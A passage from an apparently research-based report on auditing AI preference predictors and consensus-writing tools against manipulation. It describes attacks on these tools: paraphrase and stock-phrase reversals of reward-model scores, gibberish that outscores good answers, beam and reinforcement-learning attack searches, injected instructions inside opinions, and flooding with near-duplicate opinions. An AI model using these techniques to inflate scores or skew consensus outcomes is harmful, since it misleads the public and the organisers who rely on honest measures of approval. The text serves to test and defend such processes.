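| Campaigning to release "wrongfully" → "rightfully" convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" → "shave" him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Finding a briefcase and looking for its "owner" → "key" | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Setting traps to kill "stray cats" → "rats" | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

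Rewording the scenarios moved people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and 1.18 for Llama 3.1. Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, was only slightly closer to people than plain Llama, at 1.25. People's ratings of the original and reworded scenarios correlated at only 0.54, compared with 0.99 for GPT-4o-mini. The evidence of a difference from people is weaker for Llama and Centaur, whose correlations (0.80 and 0.83) did not differ significantly from the human figure after a correction for multiple tests. However, a separate regression test still found that both models responded to the rewording differently from people.

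An attacker could use this weakness to make an unpopular norm look like a popular one. In this invented example, the company's norm is "A chatbot may keep users' personal details unless they object." A popular rival is "A chatbot must delete users' personal details unless they have agreed to storage." The company copies the rival and changes the condition: "A chatbot must delete users' personal details unless they have not objected to storage." A user who has never opened the settings menu has neither agreed nor objected, so the rival requires the chatbot to delete their details, while the company's version lets it keep them.

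Suppose 75 percent of people approve of the rival and 40 percent approve of the company's norm. A predictor that treats the copy as another version of the rival might predict 72 percent approval for it. The copy requires the same behaviour as the company's plain text, so about 40 percent of people who understand it should approve, and the approval gap is 32 points. Some people would also misread the double negative, so panel members who see only the sentence may make the same mistake as the predictor, which would hide the gap. This is another reason to show them what the chatbot would do.

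These models are old, and several of the reworded scenarios were too bizarre to resemble a serious norm. A current model would very probably detect the difference between "agreed" and "not objected" if asked to compare the two norms. But a preference predictor also has to estimate how much a particular person would mind the change, and recent models still differ from people in judgements of this kind.

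Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, had five models and two groups of people (125 and 742) judge a physician who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. When rating how moral the physician was, the models put these choices in the same order as people did. But they credited a physician who reported the fraud with a stronger wish to help than people did, and with less selfishness and hostility. In four of the five models, competitive motives were also less strongly linked to the judgement of character than in people. If the same holds for norms, a text that reveals a company's self-interest would lose more approval among people than predicted. Nobody seems to have tested this, but an audit could easily include it.

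### Agreement bias and narrow answers

Some survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read. To measure this agreement bias, researchers include opposing statements in the same questionnaire, such as "I welcome changes at work" and "I dislike changes at work". Someone who agrees with both is probably responding to the format more than to the content.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, measured the bias in a new class of products called decision models. These return a probability for every point on a rating scale and write no text, so their output is very similar to what a preference predictor must produce. The benchmark was a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees with 68 questions about work and organisational change. Each model received the profiles of 100 of these employees and predicted their answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was available both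 as a text generator and as a decision model. Its answers leaned towards agreement by 0.53 human standard deviations as a text generator and by 1.48 as a decision model. The two versions received different prompts and may not be the same model underneath, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the output format.

An agreement bias of that size would favour whoever writes the statement. An auditor can check for it by having the predictor score a norm and its opposite. If the predictor gives 62 percent approval for "A chatbot should delete personal details by default" and 58 percent for "A chatbot should keep personal details by default", at least 20 percent of the participants would have to approve of both. People show some agreement bias too, so the panel should also rate both statements.

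Simulated answers also vary too little. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), an earlier audit of 37 models on the same survey, found that a typical simulated respondent's answers had a standard deviation of 0.79 points across questions, compared with 1.19 for a real respondent's. Differences between respondents were also too small. In the later audit, when Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė rounded each decision model's prediction to a single answer, the spread of answers to a typical question was 24 to 59 percent of the human spread.

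Because approval is a yes-or-no quantity, rounding predictions can magnify the effect of a small change in wording. Suppose a predictor gives each of 100 participants a 49 percent chance of approving of a norm. If the process rounds each prediction to yes or no, predicted approval is zero. An attacker who adds a slightly warmer phrase that raises every probability to 51 percent raises predicted approval to 100 percent. If the process adds up the probabilities instead, the same phrase raises predicted approval only from 49 to 51 percent. The audit's results also favour keeping the probabilities because, averaged over respondents, they were much closer to the real distribution of answers than the rounded predictions were.

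The employees' profiles contained little useful information. A statistical model that used the same profile fields predicted people's answers only 1 percent better than assuming that everyone answers like the rest of the population. A predictor that reads a participant's own opinions and ratings has more information, so its answers might vary more realistically. Newer models may not help. In five of the ten product lines that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared, the newest text-generating model resembled the human sample less than an earlier release did, and in none was it clearly closer.

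### Different scores for the same meaning

A wording attack doesn't need a slogan or a disguised duty if the predictor's score changes when synonyms replace a few words. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines this weakness for reward models, which the Habermas Machine adapts to predict individual preferences. Let $R(x, y)$ be the model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let people prefer answer $y^w$ to answer $y^l$. The rewritten answers $\tilde{y}^w$ and $\tilde{y}^l$ keep the same content, and people still prefer the first. The model is unstable if

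$$R(x, y^w) > R(x, y^l) \quad \text{but} \quad R(x, \tilde{y}^w) < R(x, \tilde{y}^l)$$

In one example, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The better answer suggests deep breathing or mindfulness instead, and the worse one expresses gladness that the user enjoys drinking. After the researchers lightly paraphrased both answers without changing the advice, the reward model scored the worse one higher. They produced such reversals in four reward models, including two recent ones from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family.

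They also reversed preferences by adding stock phrases. They gave the better answer a warning that the text might be harmful, and the worse one a sentence calling the text "helpful and safe". Somebody who proposes a norm could easily add a sentence like the second one to their own text. A wording test would allow it because it doesn't instruct the model to do anything.

These experiments do not measure how often paraphrasing succeeds. The researchers kept only the pairs on which an attack had worked, so the models' accuracy on the altered pairs was zero by design. They searched for paraphrases using the model's internal gradients, which show the words that affect the score most and which outsiders cannot normally access. The results do show that such paraphrases exist and that the errors they cause are hard to correct. On a set of safety-related answers, the two proposed corrections restored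 between 20 and 44 percent of the preferences that paraphrasing had reversed in the Skywork models. The better correction restored 81 and 95 percent of those that the stock phrases had reversed, so a defence that catches self-praise may still miss a change of synonyms.

The result on reversals between two answers carries over fairly directly to the Habermas Machine, where predicted rankings decide which drafts make the shortlist. Whether it carries over to the share of people who approve of one norm depends on whether the error is the same for everyone. Bang and colleagues reworded one survey's questions without changing their meaning and asked their simulated respondents again, and every type of persona became less consistent. If some people's answers go up and others go down, the total may barely move. An attacker needs a paraphrase that moves most of them the same way, so an auditor should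 measure the change in total predicted approval as well as the changes for individuals.

### Emotional appeals, false authority and invented statistics

Someone promoting a norm may also try ordinary propaganda. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested several kinds on language models that write consensus statements. The study took groups of opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments, replaced one opinion in each group with an attack text, and checked whether the resulting statement favored a different side. Emotional appeals, false claims of expert support and misleading statistics changed the outcome less often than direct orders.

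This result doesn't show that rhetoric is a weak form of attack, because nearly all the emotional and statistical texts also include instructions about what the consensus statement should contain. One cites an invented survey with 87 percent public support, then adds that the statement should reflect this agreement. A detection model flagged more than 99 percent of the attack texts for every type of rhetoric and none of the genuine opinions, which suggests that the attacks didn't read like ordinary arguments. To isolate the effect of rhetoric, a tester would have to remove every reference to the consensus statement, keep the invented survey, and rerun the comparison. Even then, a model that predicts approval might respond differently from one that writes a statement.

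Invented statistics may persuade the human panel as well as the predictor. Organisers can't detect this from the panel's ratings, so they need to check factual claims separately.

### Why good average accuracy is not enough

Simulated respondents are often useful despite these errors. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually fair test on a survey of residents of Baltimore, Maryland. They simulated 1,271 people who had taken the 2025 survey by giving GPT-4.1 each person's profile and answers to 258 questions. They then predicted the results for 22 new questions and registered the predictions before the 2026 survey began, so the model could not have seen the answers.

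The predictions ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 would be a perfect ranking). The median error in the average answer was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictions were even better at ranking questions by how much they would divide city residents from county residents (0.88), but poor at ranking them by how much people would disagree with one another (0.31) or by the difference between conservatives and liberals (0.08). The ideological differences on these mostly local questions were so small that estimates from two random halves of the real sample barely agreed either.

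This is good performance for choosing survey questions, but an auditor should look at the individual errors behind the median. Two of the 22 predictions missed by more than 0.3. On another question, the simulation predicted that 64 percent of residents had opened their windows in the past 24 hours, but the real figure was 37.5 percent. That error occurred even though nobody had written the question to mislead the model. A promoter could exploit an overestimate that large, and a blocker an underestimate.

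A predictor's average error only loosely limits how many texts it can get badly wrong. If the average absolute error over a set of texts is $\varepsilon$, the share of texts with an error of at least $t$ can be as high as $\varepsilon / t$. An average error of 6 points therefore allows up to a fifth of the texts to be wrong by 30 points or more. This limit doesn't cover a text that an attacker writes to exploit the predictor's errors, because it applies only to texts like the ones in the test.

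Selecting the wording with the highest predicted approval exploits the predictor's errors even when every candidate is an ordinary text. Write the predicted approval of wording $s$ as $P(s) = A(s) + e(s)$, where $A(s)$ is real approval and $e(s)$ is the predictor's error. Suppose the company drafts 1,000 versions of a norm that 45 percent of people approve of on average. Real approval varies little between versions, with a standard deviation of 2 points, because people mostly react to what the norm requires. The predictor's errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the two vary independently and follow normal distributions, the version with the highest prediction will typically have predicted approval of about 62 percent and real approval of about 47 percent.

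The company gained 17 points in the prediction, about 15 of which are error. It only had to pick the highest-scoring version, without knowing which versions the predictor overrated, because the errors varied more than real approval did. The average error across all 1,000 versions is zero, so testing the predictor on a random sample of them would not reveal the problem. The predictor would make many of the same errors on real versions of one norm, which makes this kind of search less productive than the example suggests, but an attacker can also look for better candidates than random drafts.

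A predictor's accuracy also depends on its set-up. Cummins re-examined a well-known study of simulated voters using 66 defensible combinations of model, settings and prompt. The correlation between the simulated and human patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 across these combinations. In a separate test of 252 combinations, those that did well on one measure often did badly on another. An organiser with a stake in the result could therefore choose a favourable combination without changing the wording of any norm. To prevent this, the organisers should commit to one version before they see the proposals, and the auditor should test that exact version.

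The moral scenarios show that testing a model only on familiar texts can be misleading. GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with people's at 0.99 on the 30 original scenarios, but at only 0.53 on the reworded ones. The test set for a predictor of approval should therefore include rewrites that keep the duty each norm imposes and small edits that reverse it, with human ratings for both.

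## How testers search for attack wordings

An auditor who writes every test text by hand will mostly find weaknesses they already suspected. An automated search can try thousands of wordings and keep the ones that the predictor scores highest, including some that nobody would have thought to write. For the norm "A chatbot may keep users' personal details unless they object", it would go like this:

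1. The tester fixes the norm's meaning by writing sample conversations and recording what it requires in each. For example, the chatbot may keep the details of a user who has never opened the settings menu.
2. A language model writes a batch of rewordings.
3. The predictor scores each one, using the participants' data.
4. A second model applies each rewording to the sample conversations. The tester discards any that give a different answer or read unnaturally.
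5. The tester keeps the best-scoring survivors, has the first model rewrite those, and goes round again until the search budget runs out.
6. The human reference panel rates the finalists, the original text and a random handful of the discarded low scorers that kept the meaning. The random ones show how large the approval gap is without any selection.

A long search will find wordings that the model in step 4 wrongly accepts, as well as wordings that the predictor overrates. People therefore have to check the finalists' meaning again before the panel rates them.

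### Why selection alone inflates the score

The company's 1,000 drafts have already shown that picking the top scorer inflates predicted approval even when the rewordings are random. A short calculation gives the size of the effect for any number of drafts. Suppose that $K$ wordings of a norm all have the same real approval, and that the predictor's errors on them are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The wording with the highest prediction is then simply the one with the largest error. If $Z_1, \dots, Z_K$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the winner's average over-prediction is

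$$\sigma \, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_K)\big] = \sigma \kappa_K$$

The constant $\kappa_K$ is about 2.07 for 32 wordings and 3.24 for 1,000. With errors of 4 points, predicted approval is about 8 points too high for the best of 32 wordings and about 13 points too high for the best of 1,000. If half the public approves of the norm, the best of 1,000 will typically have a predicted approval of 63 percent and pass a 60 percent threshold.

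Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) lists several definitions, including the difference between the selected option's estimate and its true average. For a norm, that difference is the approval gap of the winning wording.

The inflation is smaller if the wordings differ in real approval, because some of the winner's lead is then genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that covers this case. If real approval varies between wordings with standard deviation $s$, the average over-prediction due to selection is

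$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2}} \, \kappa_K$$

Errors that all the wordings share don't affect which one wins, so the formula leaves them out. They are still part of every wording's approval gap, including the original's. In Hu and Tang's experiments, roughly half of the error variance was common to all the rewrites in a batch. The table shows how many points selection alone adds to predicted approval when the errors have a standard deviation of 4 points.

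| Wordings compared | Equal popularity, independent errors | Real approval varies by 2 points | Equal popularity, half of error variance shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 32 | 8.3 | 7.4 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 13.0 | 11.6 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 15.4 | 13.8 | 10.9 |

The worst case is when all the wordings are equally popular. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) shows this for a related selection problem. Rewordings of one norm come close to this case because they all require the same behaviour.

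Hu and Tang also measured the effect in practice. They had language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions, keeping a new version whenever it scored better on a set of test items. The final score on that set was higher than the accuracy on unseen items by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh items removed the average bias in the reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

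That remedy only partly works here. Their errors depended on which items happened to be in the test set, so new items brought new errors. A preference predictor's error on a slogan comes from the slogan itself, so scoring the same text again will give the same inflated figure. Predicting the approval of new participants would remove only the errors specific to the old ones, so the fresh evidence has to come from real people.

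A process can inflate its own results in this way without an attacker. If it drafts 32 statements, as the Habermas Machine can, and adopts the one with the highest predicted approval, the first column of the table applies to that statement. Selection also distorts comparisons between proposers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated a public chatbot ranking in which developers could test variants privately and publish only the best. Testing 20 variants raised the expected top score by about 50 points, and a weaker family of models could overtake a stronger one. Similarly, a company that can score 1,000 drafts has an advantage over a volunteer who submits one draft of an equally popular norm.

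So much searching can also ruin the text, depending on the scorer's errors. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied when this happens to chatbot answers. The result of picking the best-scoring of 64 answers depends almost entirely on how the scorer behaves at the highest scores, because about half the time the winner comes from the top 1 percent of the score distribution. If the errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, the winner's real quality keeps rising as the number of answers grows. If very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, the highest scores are mostly due to error, and real quality eventually falls back to the average. If the errors are largest for the worst answers, heavy searching can do worse than picking at random. In the public data that Gui and colleagues examined, such failures were rare and all occurred in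 code generation.

The winning wording is often decent, and perhaps slightly better than the original, but the inflated prediction of public agreement can still put an unpopular norm above the threshold.

### Search methods and what each one misses

Testers can generate and improve the wordings in several ways. The methods differ in the access they need, and each has a blind spot.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | What it tends to miss |
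|---|---|---|---|
| Best of n: write many drafts, keep the top scorer | Scores | One score per draft | Wordings that the drafting model rarely produces |
| Beam or evolutionary rewriting: improve the best drafts step by step | Scores | Thousands of scores or more | Wordings that need several changes at once before the score rises |
| Gradient-guided word swaps | The model's internals | Computing time on a copy of the model | Fluent wordings |
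| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | A very large number of scores | Hundreds of GPU-hours | Variety, since training can settle on a few tricks |
| Search on a substitute, then transfer | Published data or less | A few scores from the real predictor | Errors peculiar to the real predictor |

Best-of-n sampling is the natural starting point because it shows what an unskilled attacker could do. But if the drafting model writes a damaging phrase only once in 10,000 drafts, a sample of 1,000 drafts has about a 10 percent chance of containing it.

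Testers can get further with beam search. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) used it on reward models and two kinds of search-engine model in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. At each step they made 16 small edits to each of 16 current versions, scored all 256 results and kept the best 16, for up to 512 steps. (An evolutionary search is similar but also combines parts of different versions.) With reward models, they tried to make an answer that people had rejected score higher than the one people preferred. The attack succeeded in 99.3 percent of cases, after an average of 49 edits, when a language model proposed replacement words that fitted the context. Swaps guided by the reward model's own gradients succeeded in 95.3 percent of cases and took 94 edits.

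The method that needed less access therefore worked better, and its texts were much more readable. A norm would be harder to attack because the edits must preserve its meaning, a rule Tamber and colleagues did not have. In one of their examples, a passage about trees ends with sentences about coffee. Step 4 of the loop would reject most texts like that, so the 99.3 percent figure is a poor guide to how often a search would succeed with a norm.

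Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, built something like that rule into the search. They wanted clearly good or bad answers that the reward model scored as the opposite. Their method writes an answer one word at a time. A model trained to write good answers (or bad ones) suggests likely next words, and the search picks the one that pushes the score furthest in the wrong direction, with a bonus for fluency. A good answer with an unduly low score is the equivalent of a popular norm being blocked, and the method found such answers more reliably than random edits or prompting a language model with a list of attributes that might matter.

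The most thorough attacks train a model to attack. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, rewarding it for answers that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored poorly. They took the disagreement as a sign that the answer was bad. Four people then compared the final candidates with ordinary answers, without knowing which method had produced each. By their judgement, the attack succeeded in 100, 83 and 79 percent of cases against three leading reward models of the time. Replacing words with synonyms succeeded in only 13 to 20 percent.

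Bukharin and colleagues repeated the check with language models as judges. On one of the three targets, people had confirmed 83 percent of the attacks, but Llama 405B confirmed 24 percent. Part of the difference may come from a stricter rule for the models, which had to give the same verdict whichever answer came first. An auditor who used Llama instead of the human panel would still have reported that most of these attacks failed.

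Training took about 12 hours on 16 GPUs, which a company could easily afford. It also required far more scores than a live process would give an outsider, who would have to train on a substitute model and hope that the attacks also worked on the real one. Bukharin and colleagues found that their attacks transferred weakly or not at all from one reward model to another. This is only limited reassurance, because the attacks were partly built not to transfer. For example, when they attacked the largest model, one of the two other models they tested for transfer was one that the attack had been trained to get a low score from.

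Someone who wanted a wording to transfer to the real predictor would instead look for one that several substitutes all overrate. Preference predictors may well share such errors, since simulated respondents from two different model families both overreacted to framing. Published material may also be enough to build a close copy of the predictor. An auditor can test this by building a substitute from that material alone, using it to search for wordings, and submitting a few of the best to the real predictor.

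### Gibberish that outscores good answers

In the most extreme result so far, the winning texts are gibberish. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, had a language model answer ordinary prompts, then used a fixed table to replace every token (a word or piece of a word) with a different one. The output was a jumble of code fragments, punctuation and words from several languages. They scored it with a reward model and used reinforcement learning to train the language model to raise the score. The attack needed no access to the reward model's internals.

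Zhang and colleagues targeted a model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family that had come first on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models. They tried two replacement tables and produced 800 answers with each. With the first table, 97.6 percent of the answers scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, and with the second, all of them did. The gibberish answers averaged 33.6 points with the first table and 43.8 with the second, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers. Against a second reward model, the success rates were 97.9 and 92.9 percent.

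Random tokens, by contrast, averaged −3.4 points and never beat GPT-5. The reward model judged both ordinary answers and random tokens correctly, so testing only those would have revealed no problem. A search can find errors that a benchmark misses because it looks for the highest-scoring texts instead of using a fixed collection.

Nobody could use this attack on a norm in its current form. Any moderator would delete the text, and a readability filter that rejects passages whose words are very hard to predict from the preceding words would also catch it. A length limit would also help. When Zhang and colleagues truncated the answers from the first table, even the first 1,792 tokens scored below GPT-5's average, and the score jumped only when they restored the last 256.

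Neither defence is very effective against fluent attacks. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) included an attack that builds its added text from words to which a language model assigns high probability, and a sample of the results passed the paper's readability filter. A flattering clause about fairness or safety would also pass, since it is ordinary prose. A filter is still useful because it limits the texts attackers can use, but the auditor should run the search with the filter on and report what gets through.

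### Results depend on the search budget

Tamber and colleagues showed that a light search for attack wordings can be badly misleading. They trained a search-engine model to resist typos and swapped words, then tried to use those same edits to push irrelevant passages to the top of its results.

| Model | Success with light search | Success with heavy search |
|---|---|---|
| No special training | 72.2% | 99.7% |
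| Trained to resist the edits | 9.3% | 78.0% |

The light search kept 8 versions, tried 8 edits on each and stopped after 128 steps, so it scored at most about 8,000 texts per attack. The heavy search kept 16 versions, tried 16 edits on each and ran for up to 512 steps, so it could score 16 times as many. The training had mostly made the attack slower, but an auditor who had run only the light search would have concluded that it had almost solved the problem.

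The numbers come from a model that matches documents to queries, so there is no reason to expect the same numbers for predicted approval. The pattern is likely to carry over, though, because a search against any scoring model accumulates small gains, and a defence that shrinks each gain can be overcome with more steps. Howe and colleagues found that success rose smoothly as attackers used more computing power, both on undefended classifiers and on ones trained to resist attack. Two of their tasks used human judgements of which answer was more helpful or more harmless, which is fairly close to predicting approval.

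A single success rate therefore means little. The auditor should report a curve, with the number of scored texts along the bottom and the share of norms successfully attacked up the side, and draw a separate curve for each search method and level of access. If a process lets each account score 20 drafts, readers can then look up what one account could achieve, and what fifty could. (A limit on queries does nothing about an attacker with a good substitute, which needs its own curve.)

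The panel makes this expensive. Suppose the auditor attacks 20 norms and sends the panel each original, along with the best wording found after 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 scored texts. That makes 100 texts, so if 400 people rate each text and each person rates 10, the auditor needs 4,000 people. A cheaper plan is to plot predicted approval at every budget, which adds no cost, and have people rate only the originals and the wordings from two or three points on the curve. Even a full curve ends at the largest budget tested, so how far it applies to larger budgets has to be considered when setting the safety margin.

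### Training the predictor on the attacks

The usual defense against these attacks is adversarial training. Developers run the search themselves, add the successful attacks to the training data with the correct scores, and retrain the model. This is partly effective. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 attack examples per round, and after two rounds their attack no longer succeeded. Chatbots could train with the improved reward models for two to three times as many steps before their quality began to decline. Accuracy on a standard benchmark rose from 83.3 to 84.0 percent. The procedure took about three times as much computing as ordinary training.

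Pathmanathan and Huang attacked only the 5 percent of training examples that they expected to have the most influence, and adding the successful attacks enlarged the training data by about a tenth. The retrained models generally held up better against padding, repetition and misspellings, but not against capital letters. Accuracy on ordinary answers fell by 0.6 points on one dataset and 1.7 on the other. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that the result holds for every kind of rewriting.

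Adversarial training helped least against readable word swaps, the attacks that matter most here. When Tamber and colleagues combined four kinds of adversarial training, these swaps still succeeded against their reward model 97 percent of the time, down from 99, although they took 83 edits instead of 49. The success rate of typos and swapped words fell from 93 to 63 percent, and that of gradient-guided swaps from 95 to 65 percent. Training the model to give paraphrases similar scores, seemingly the obvious defence against tuned wording, helped very little.

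Training against one attack may also leave the model open to another. Howe and colleagues trained spam filters to resist text added at the end of a message. The largest filters also resisted text inserted just before the end fairly well, but none reliably resisted text added at the beginning. In all the models they studied, doubling both sides' computing power favoured the attacker. This advantage shrank as the models grew, so defenders could eventually overtake attackers. However, larger models are not always harder to fool. Among three Skywork reward models that Tamber and colleagues attacked, the middle-sized one was the hardest to fool, and the largest did worse than it on every attack.

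Correct scores are also harder to get for preference predictors. Bukharin and colleagues could label their attack texts as bad without asking anybody, because nearly all of them were bad. But a tuned wording of a norm may be well written and have 47 percent approval when the predictor gives it 62, and testers can only find the true figure by asking people. Collecting 20 ratings for each of 1,000 wordings would take 1,000 people rating 20 texts each, which is feasible for a company but a lot for a civic group.

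If the developers marked down every wording that the search found, the predictor could learn to score warm or plain language too low. The honest redraft "A chatbot should forget what you tell it unless you say it may remember" would then lose predicted support that it deserves. To avoid this, the training data should include high-scoring rewordings that people actually prefer. After retraining, the auditor should search again from scratch, using at least one method that the developers did not train on.

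## Flooding a process with near-duplicate opinions

Instead of tuning its norm, the company could flood the process with opinions. A model could write a hundred versions of "I'd like chatbots to remember my details unless I object", and the company could submit them all. Each would be a *near-duplicate*, a submission that repeats another's content in different words. The copies have no effect if the process counts one rating from each verified person. They help when the process gives weight to each piece of text, as can happen in scores that add up separate items, in the text a model reads before it predicts or summarises, and in the comparisons that train a reward model.

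### Scores that add up separate items

CoVal, the dataset of public criteria for judging chatbot answers, comes with a published scoring formula. In the full version, a criterion with mean rating $\bar{r}$ (from −10 to +10) and $n$ raters contributes

$$\bar{r} \times n^{1/4}$$

to the score of every answer that meets it. The score is the sum of these contributions, divided by the highest score achievable on that prompt. The fourth root gives widely rated criteria more weight, with diminishing returns.

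Participants could write their own criteria, but they never saw one another's, so each of these write-ins has exactly one rater, its author. That makes it better to split support between several criteria than to pool it:

| Who rates what | Contribution before normalisation |
|---|---|
| Five people rate the same criterion +10 | 10 × 5^¼ ≈ 15 |
| Five people each write a paraphrase of it and rate their own +10 | 5 × 10 = 50 |
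| Seventeen people give a criterion an average rating of 5 | 5 × 17^¼ ≈ 10 |
| One person writes a criterion and rates it +10 | 10 |

A typical prompt had about 17 participants, so one enthusiastic write-in counts about as much as a criterion that everybody rated and moderately liked. The formula also doesn't account for authorship, so a single participant who entered all five paraphrases would contribute 50 too. Normalisation doesn't help, because it divides the scores of all the answers to a prompt by the same number.

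This is a calculation from the formula, and nobody has reported such an attack. Hitzig and colleagues describe both the data and the scoring method as experimental, and they released the full version partly so that others could look for better ways to combine the ratings. Near-duplicates already occur in the data without any attempt at manipulation. On the question about universal basic income, four of the 13 criteria they display are requests for some form of real-world evidence: data from pilots, places that have tried the policy, historical examples, and research from other countries. An answer that cites a few foreign trials could score points on all four.

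The core version merges these near-duplicates into one criterion and weights all the criteria it keeps equally. Repeating a criterion then gives no advantage, as long as the merging step detects the repetition. Another remedy would be to weight criteria by $n$ instead of its fourth root, so that five people contribute 50 in total whether they share one criterion or write five separate ones. One person could still gain influence by entering five paraphrases, and preventing that would require a cap on each person's total contribution.

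### Repetition in what a model reads

A preference predictor or a drafting model may read many opinions at once, and repetition can influence it even without an explicit formula for combining them. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested this with yes-or-no questions on controversial topics. Four language models answered without documents, then received up to ten that contradicted their answer. The documents were either distinct or paraphrases of a single one. Distinct documents changed the answer in 63 to 68 percent of cases, depending on the model, and paraphrases in 70 to 77 percent.

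Distinct documents worked better than paraphrases when there were only one or two, but less well as the number grew. Paraphrases had a weaker effect when the model had already read one document on each side. Distinct documents then moved the largest model more than paraphrases did, although some smaller models still responded more to paraphrases. Public processes usually include opposing opinions, so the weaker effect is probably closer to what would happen in one.

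Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, presented the same 160 words from one source as either one record or four. Splitting the words into four records raised the probability of the answer they supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. Some of the effect came from the extra headers and labels around the four records. When both versions had the same number of labelled slots, the effect shrank to between 1 and 13 points.

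In a further experiment, the four records were rewrites of one invented product brief in different genres, as a campaign might produce. Presenting them separately instead of together added 10, 18 and 27 points in three models but subtracted 4 in the fourth. These were small open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the direction of the effect varied even among them, so the figures can't be used to predict what a current model would do with opinions on a norm.

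There is also evidence that repetition can be harmless. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that duplicates and paraphrases did little to improve models' answers to questions about fictional facts. That study held the correct answer constant, so the copies had no competing claim to outweigh. A contested norm does have competing claims, which makes it closer to Naphade's questions.

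Fifty people expressing the same opinion is evidence of support, whereas repeating a document doesn't make its claim any truer. A model may therefore be right to give weight to repeated opinions, but the text often doesn't show whether fifty opinions came from fifty people or from one.

### Following the number of comments or the range of views

If a model summarizes opinions before anyone drafts a norm, a flood of near-duplicates could change what the summary includes. The most direct evidence on what such summaries include comes from *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which compared 18 language models. For two of its questions, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions per question and asked participants whether their view differed from most Americans'. A model trained on human ratings then scored, from 0 to 1, how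 well each summary captured each opinion.

Every summarising model represented the self-described minority less well, with a gap of up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers selected opinions with unusual content, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04, compared with at most 0.002 for randomly chosen groups. The scoring model agreed only moderately with people (a correlation of about 0.48), but the consistent direction of the gaps suggests that models represent common views better without ignoring the others. A company that made its opinion look common could benefit from this tendency and push rival views into the apparent minority. The experiment didn't add duplicates, so it doesn't show how many would be needed.

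Some older summarization systems didn't reliably reflect how many people held each opinion. *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization* (2023) measured how widely reviewers shared the opinions in summaries of Amazon product reviews, and two of the four systems it tested did worse than a random summary. Researchers have since tried to make summaries match how common each opinion is. In *REFER* (2025), one model classifies the opinions by frequency, another writes the summary, and a third checks the summary against the frequencies and sends it back for correction. If a hundred paraphrases of one opinion were counted separately, the third model would flag a summary as biased for playing that opinion down.

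A summary that covers the full range of views, including rare ones, is much harder to flood, because more copies of an opinion add no new view. But it can give one person's opinion as much space as an opinion held by 500 people, and an attacker could exploit that by submitting several different-looking positions. It is safer to use the summary only to find out which views exist, and to measure support separately by counting people.

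### Clones among the statements

Copies can also distort a choice between statements. Suppose 60 people want chatbots to delete personal details and 40 want chatbots to keep them. The deletion norm wins a simple vote by 60 to 40. If someone submits a near-copy of the deletion norm and its supporters split evenly between the two versions, each gets 30 votes and the retention norm wins with 40.

Voting theorists call a group of candidates *clones* if no voter ranks any other candidate between them. A voting rule is *independent of clones* if adding or removing a clone never changes whether a candidate outside the group wins or whether some member of the group wins. Nicolaus Tideman introduced this criterion in 1987. Simple plurality voting fails it, as the example shows. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) notes that the Borda count, which scores candidates by how many others each voter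 ranks below them, also fails it.

The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, satisfies independence of clones, but this protection covers only exact clones. Two paraphrases stop being exact clones if even one voter or predicted ranking places a third statement between them. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) shows that with four or more candidates, none of the clone-proof rules it studied keeps its guarantee when the clones are approximate. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that paraphrases usually change the winner. But a predictor whose scores shift when synonyms replace a few words could easily rank a third statement between two paraphrases, and the guarantee would then no longer apply.

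The same problem occurs in reward models. Developers usually fit them with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a score $r$ and assumes that people choose text $x$ over text $y$ with probability

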